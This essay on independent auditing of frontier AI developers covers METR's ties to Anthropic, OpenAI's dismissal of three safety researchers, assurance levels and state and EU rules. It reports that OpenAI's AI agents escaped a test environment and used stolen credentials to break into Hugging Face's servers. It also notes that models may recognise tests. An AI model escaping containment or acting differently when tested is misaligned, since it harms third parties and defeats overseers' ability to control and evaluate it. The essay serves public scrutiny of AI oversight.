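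*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor. METR's published criticisms suggest that the ties have not made it timid, but outsiders cannot know what an evaluator with weaker ties would have written. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR, decides what it may see and can end the arrangement.

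Outsiders have also begun to test how well developers monitor the AI agents working inside their own companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that preceded these tests.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside checkers learn a lot from talking with staff, who know which questions to ask and which documents exist. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and one of them linked his dismissal to such conversations.

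OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

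OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", called this a breach of trust, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly describe the violations.

Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements who is right. An employee can have a duty to speak to an evaluator and still share something without permission. But the effect on other staff is the same either way. In their letter, the three said they feared that the communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to share may tell an evaluator as little as possible. Some of Boeing's representatives were similarly afraid to report undue pressure.

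A developer could reduce the problem by agreeing with the evaluator in advance on what staff may discuss and by letting someone outside management decide whether an employee broke the agreement. California's law protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but its list of recipients does not include an evaluator the company has invited.

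### Four levels of assurance

A review by METR can involve three people reading a report or a team spending eleven weeks inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell such reviews apart.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
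| AAL-2 | More about the company as a whole, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More again, taking fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

By this scale, even an audit at AAL-2 could not rule out a determined fraud like Volkswagen's. It might catch an omission like Boeing's, since an auditor with access to internal records could have found the simulator result. The levels concern only deception by the company. If a model recognises tests, an auditor with every document and the full cooperation of an honest developer could still reach the wrong conclusion.

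Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their own measures, make them disclose financial relationships and require a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer. They want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and research into payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would supervise the auditors. The Gujarat trial tested some similar reforms on pollution auditors, with good results. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of doing audits and an interest in a larger market for them.

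### What the rules require

American states have so far mainly required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires both, with critical incidents reported within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027, with incidents reported within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, or 0.2% of that threshold.

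Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it meets the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the riskiest models agree to have independent outside evaluators test those models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, much as the European Commission can now test cars.

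The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary too. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

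| Rule | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who informs the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No audit required; the developer picks any evaluator it uses | The developer, if anyone | The developer, on terms it agrees |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Presumably the developer, which has the duty to get an audit | Presumably the developer | Mainly the developer |
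| EU code of practice | The developer, subject to rules on qualifications and independence | The developer | The developer, which must give adequate access |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer, on terms it agrees |

None of these arrangements has an official assign the auditor or a common fund pay the fee. Random assignment would be hard at present because there are few qualified evaluators, but a regulator could still approve the auditor's appointment and dismissal. The state laws do let officials compare a developer's published framework with later events. If the developer's own incident reports show that it ignored the framework, officials can see that without an audit.

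### The case for developers testing their own models

Developers have the best access to their models and usually employ the people who understand them best. They can test a model during training, before any outsider knows it exists, and can examine its internal workings as well as its answers. They have the computing power to search 481 million transcripts. An outside evaluator with two and a half full-time staff could not replace this work, but it could repeat a sample of the tests and add some that the developer did not expect.

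Speed is another advantage of self-testing. Developers release models every few months and change them in between. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings may become misleading within days or weeks. If every change had to wait for an outside review, developers would either slow down or put reviewers under the kind of time pressure the FAA's staff faced when the MAX was behind schedule. One answer is to combine occasional deep audits with automatic checks, and to repeat the audit after a major release or a serious incident.

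Secrecy can also be legitimate. A full account of how a model helped someone design a weapon would be dangerous to publish. Details of training and computing power would help competitors and might speed up a race that worries developers. These are good reasons to limit who sees the evidence, but weaker reasons to let the developer alone decide what the evaluator may publish, since the developer could remove embarrassing information along with the dangerous information.

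The lack of agreed standards is perhaps the best argument against relying on formal audits now. An auditor can check accounts because accountants agree on what correct accounts look like. Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify or disprove, so the more urgent task is to produce better evidence. A premature standard could do harm if developers trained their models to pass it, much as Volkswagen's engineers built their software around a precise standard.

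Cotra wants developers to publish more, but she still wants outside investigators to pursue their own hypotheses and share as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the quality of the investigators' work, and a company would find it harder to benefit from hiring friendly investigators. Those scientists can judge much less when a developer redacts most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did in November.
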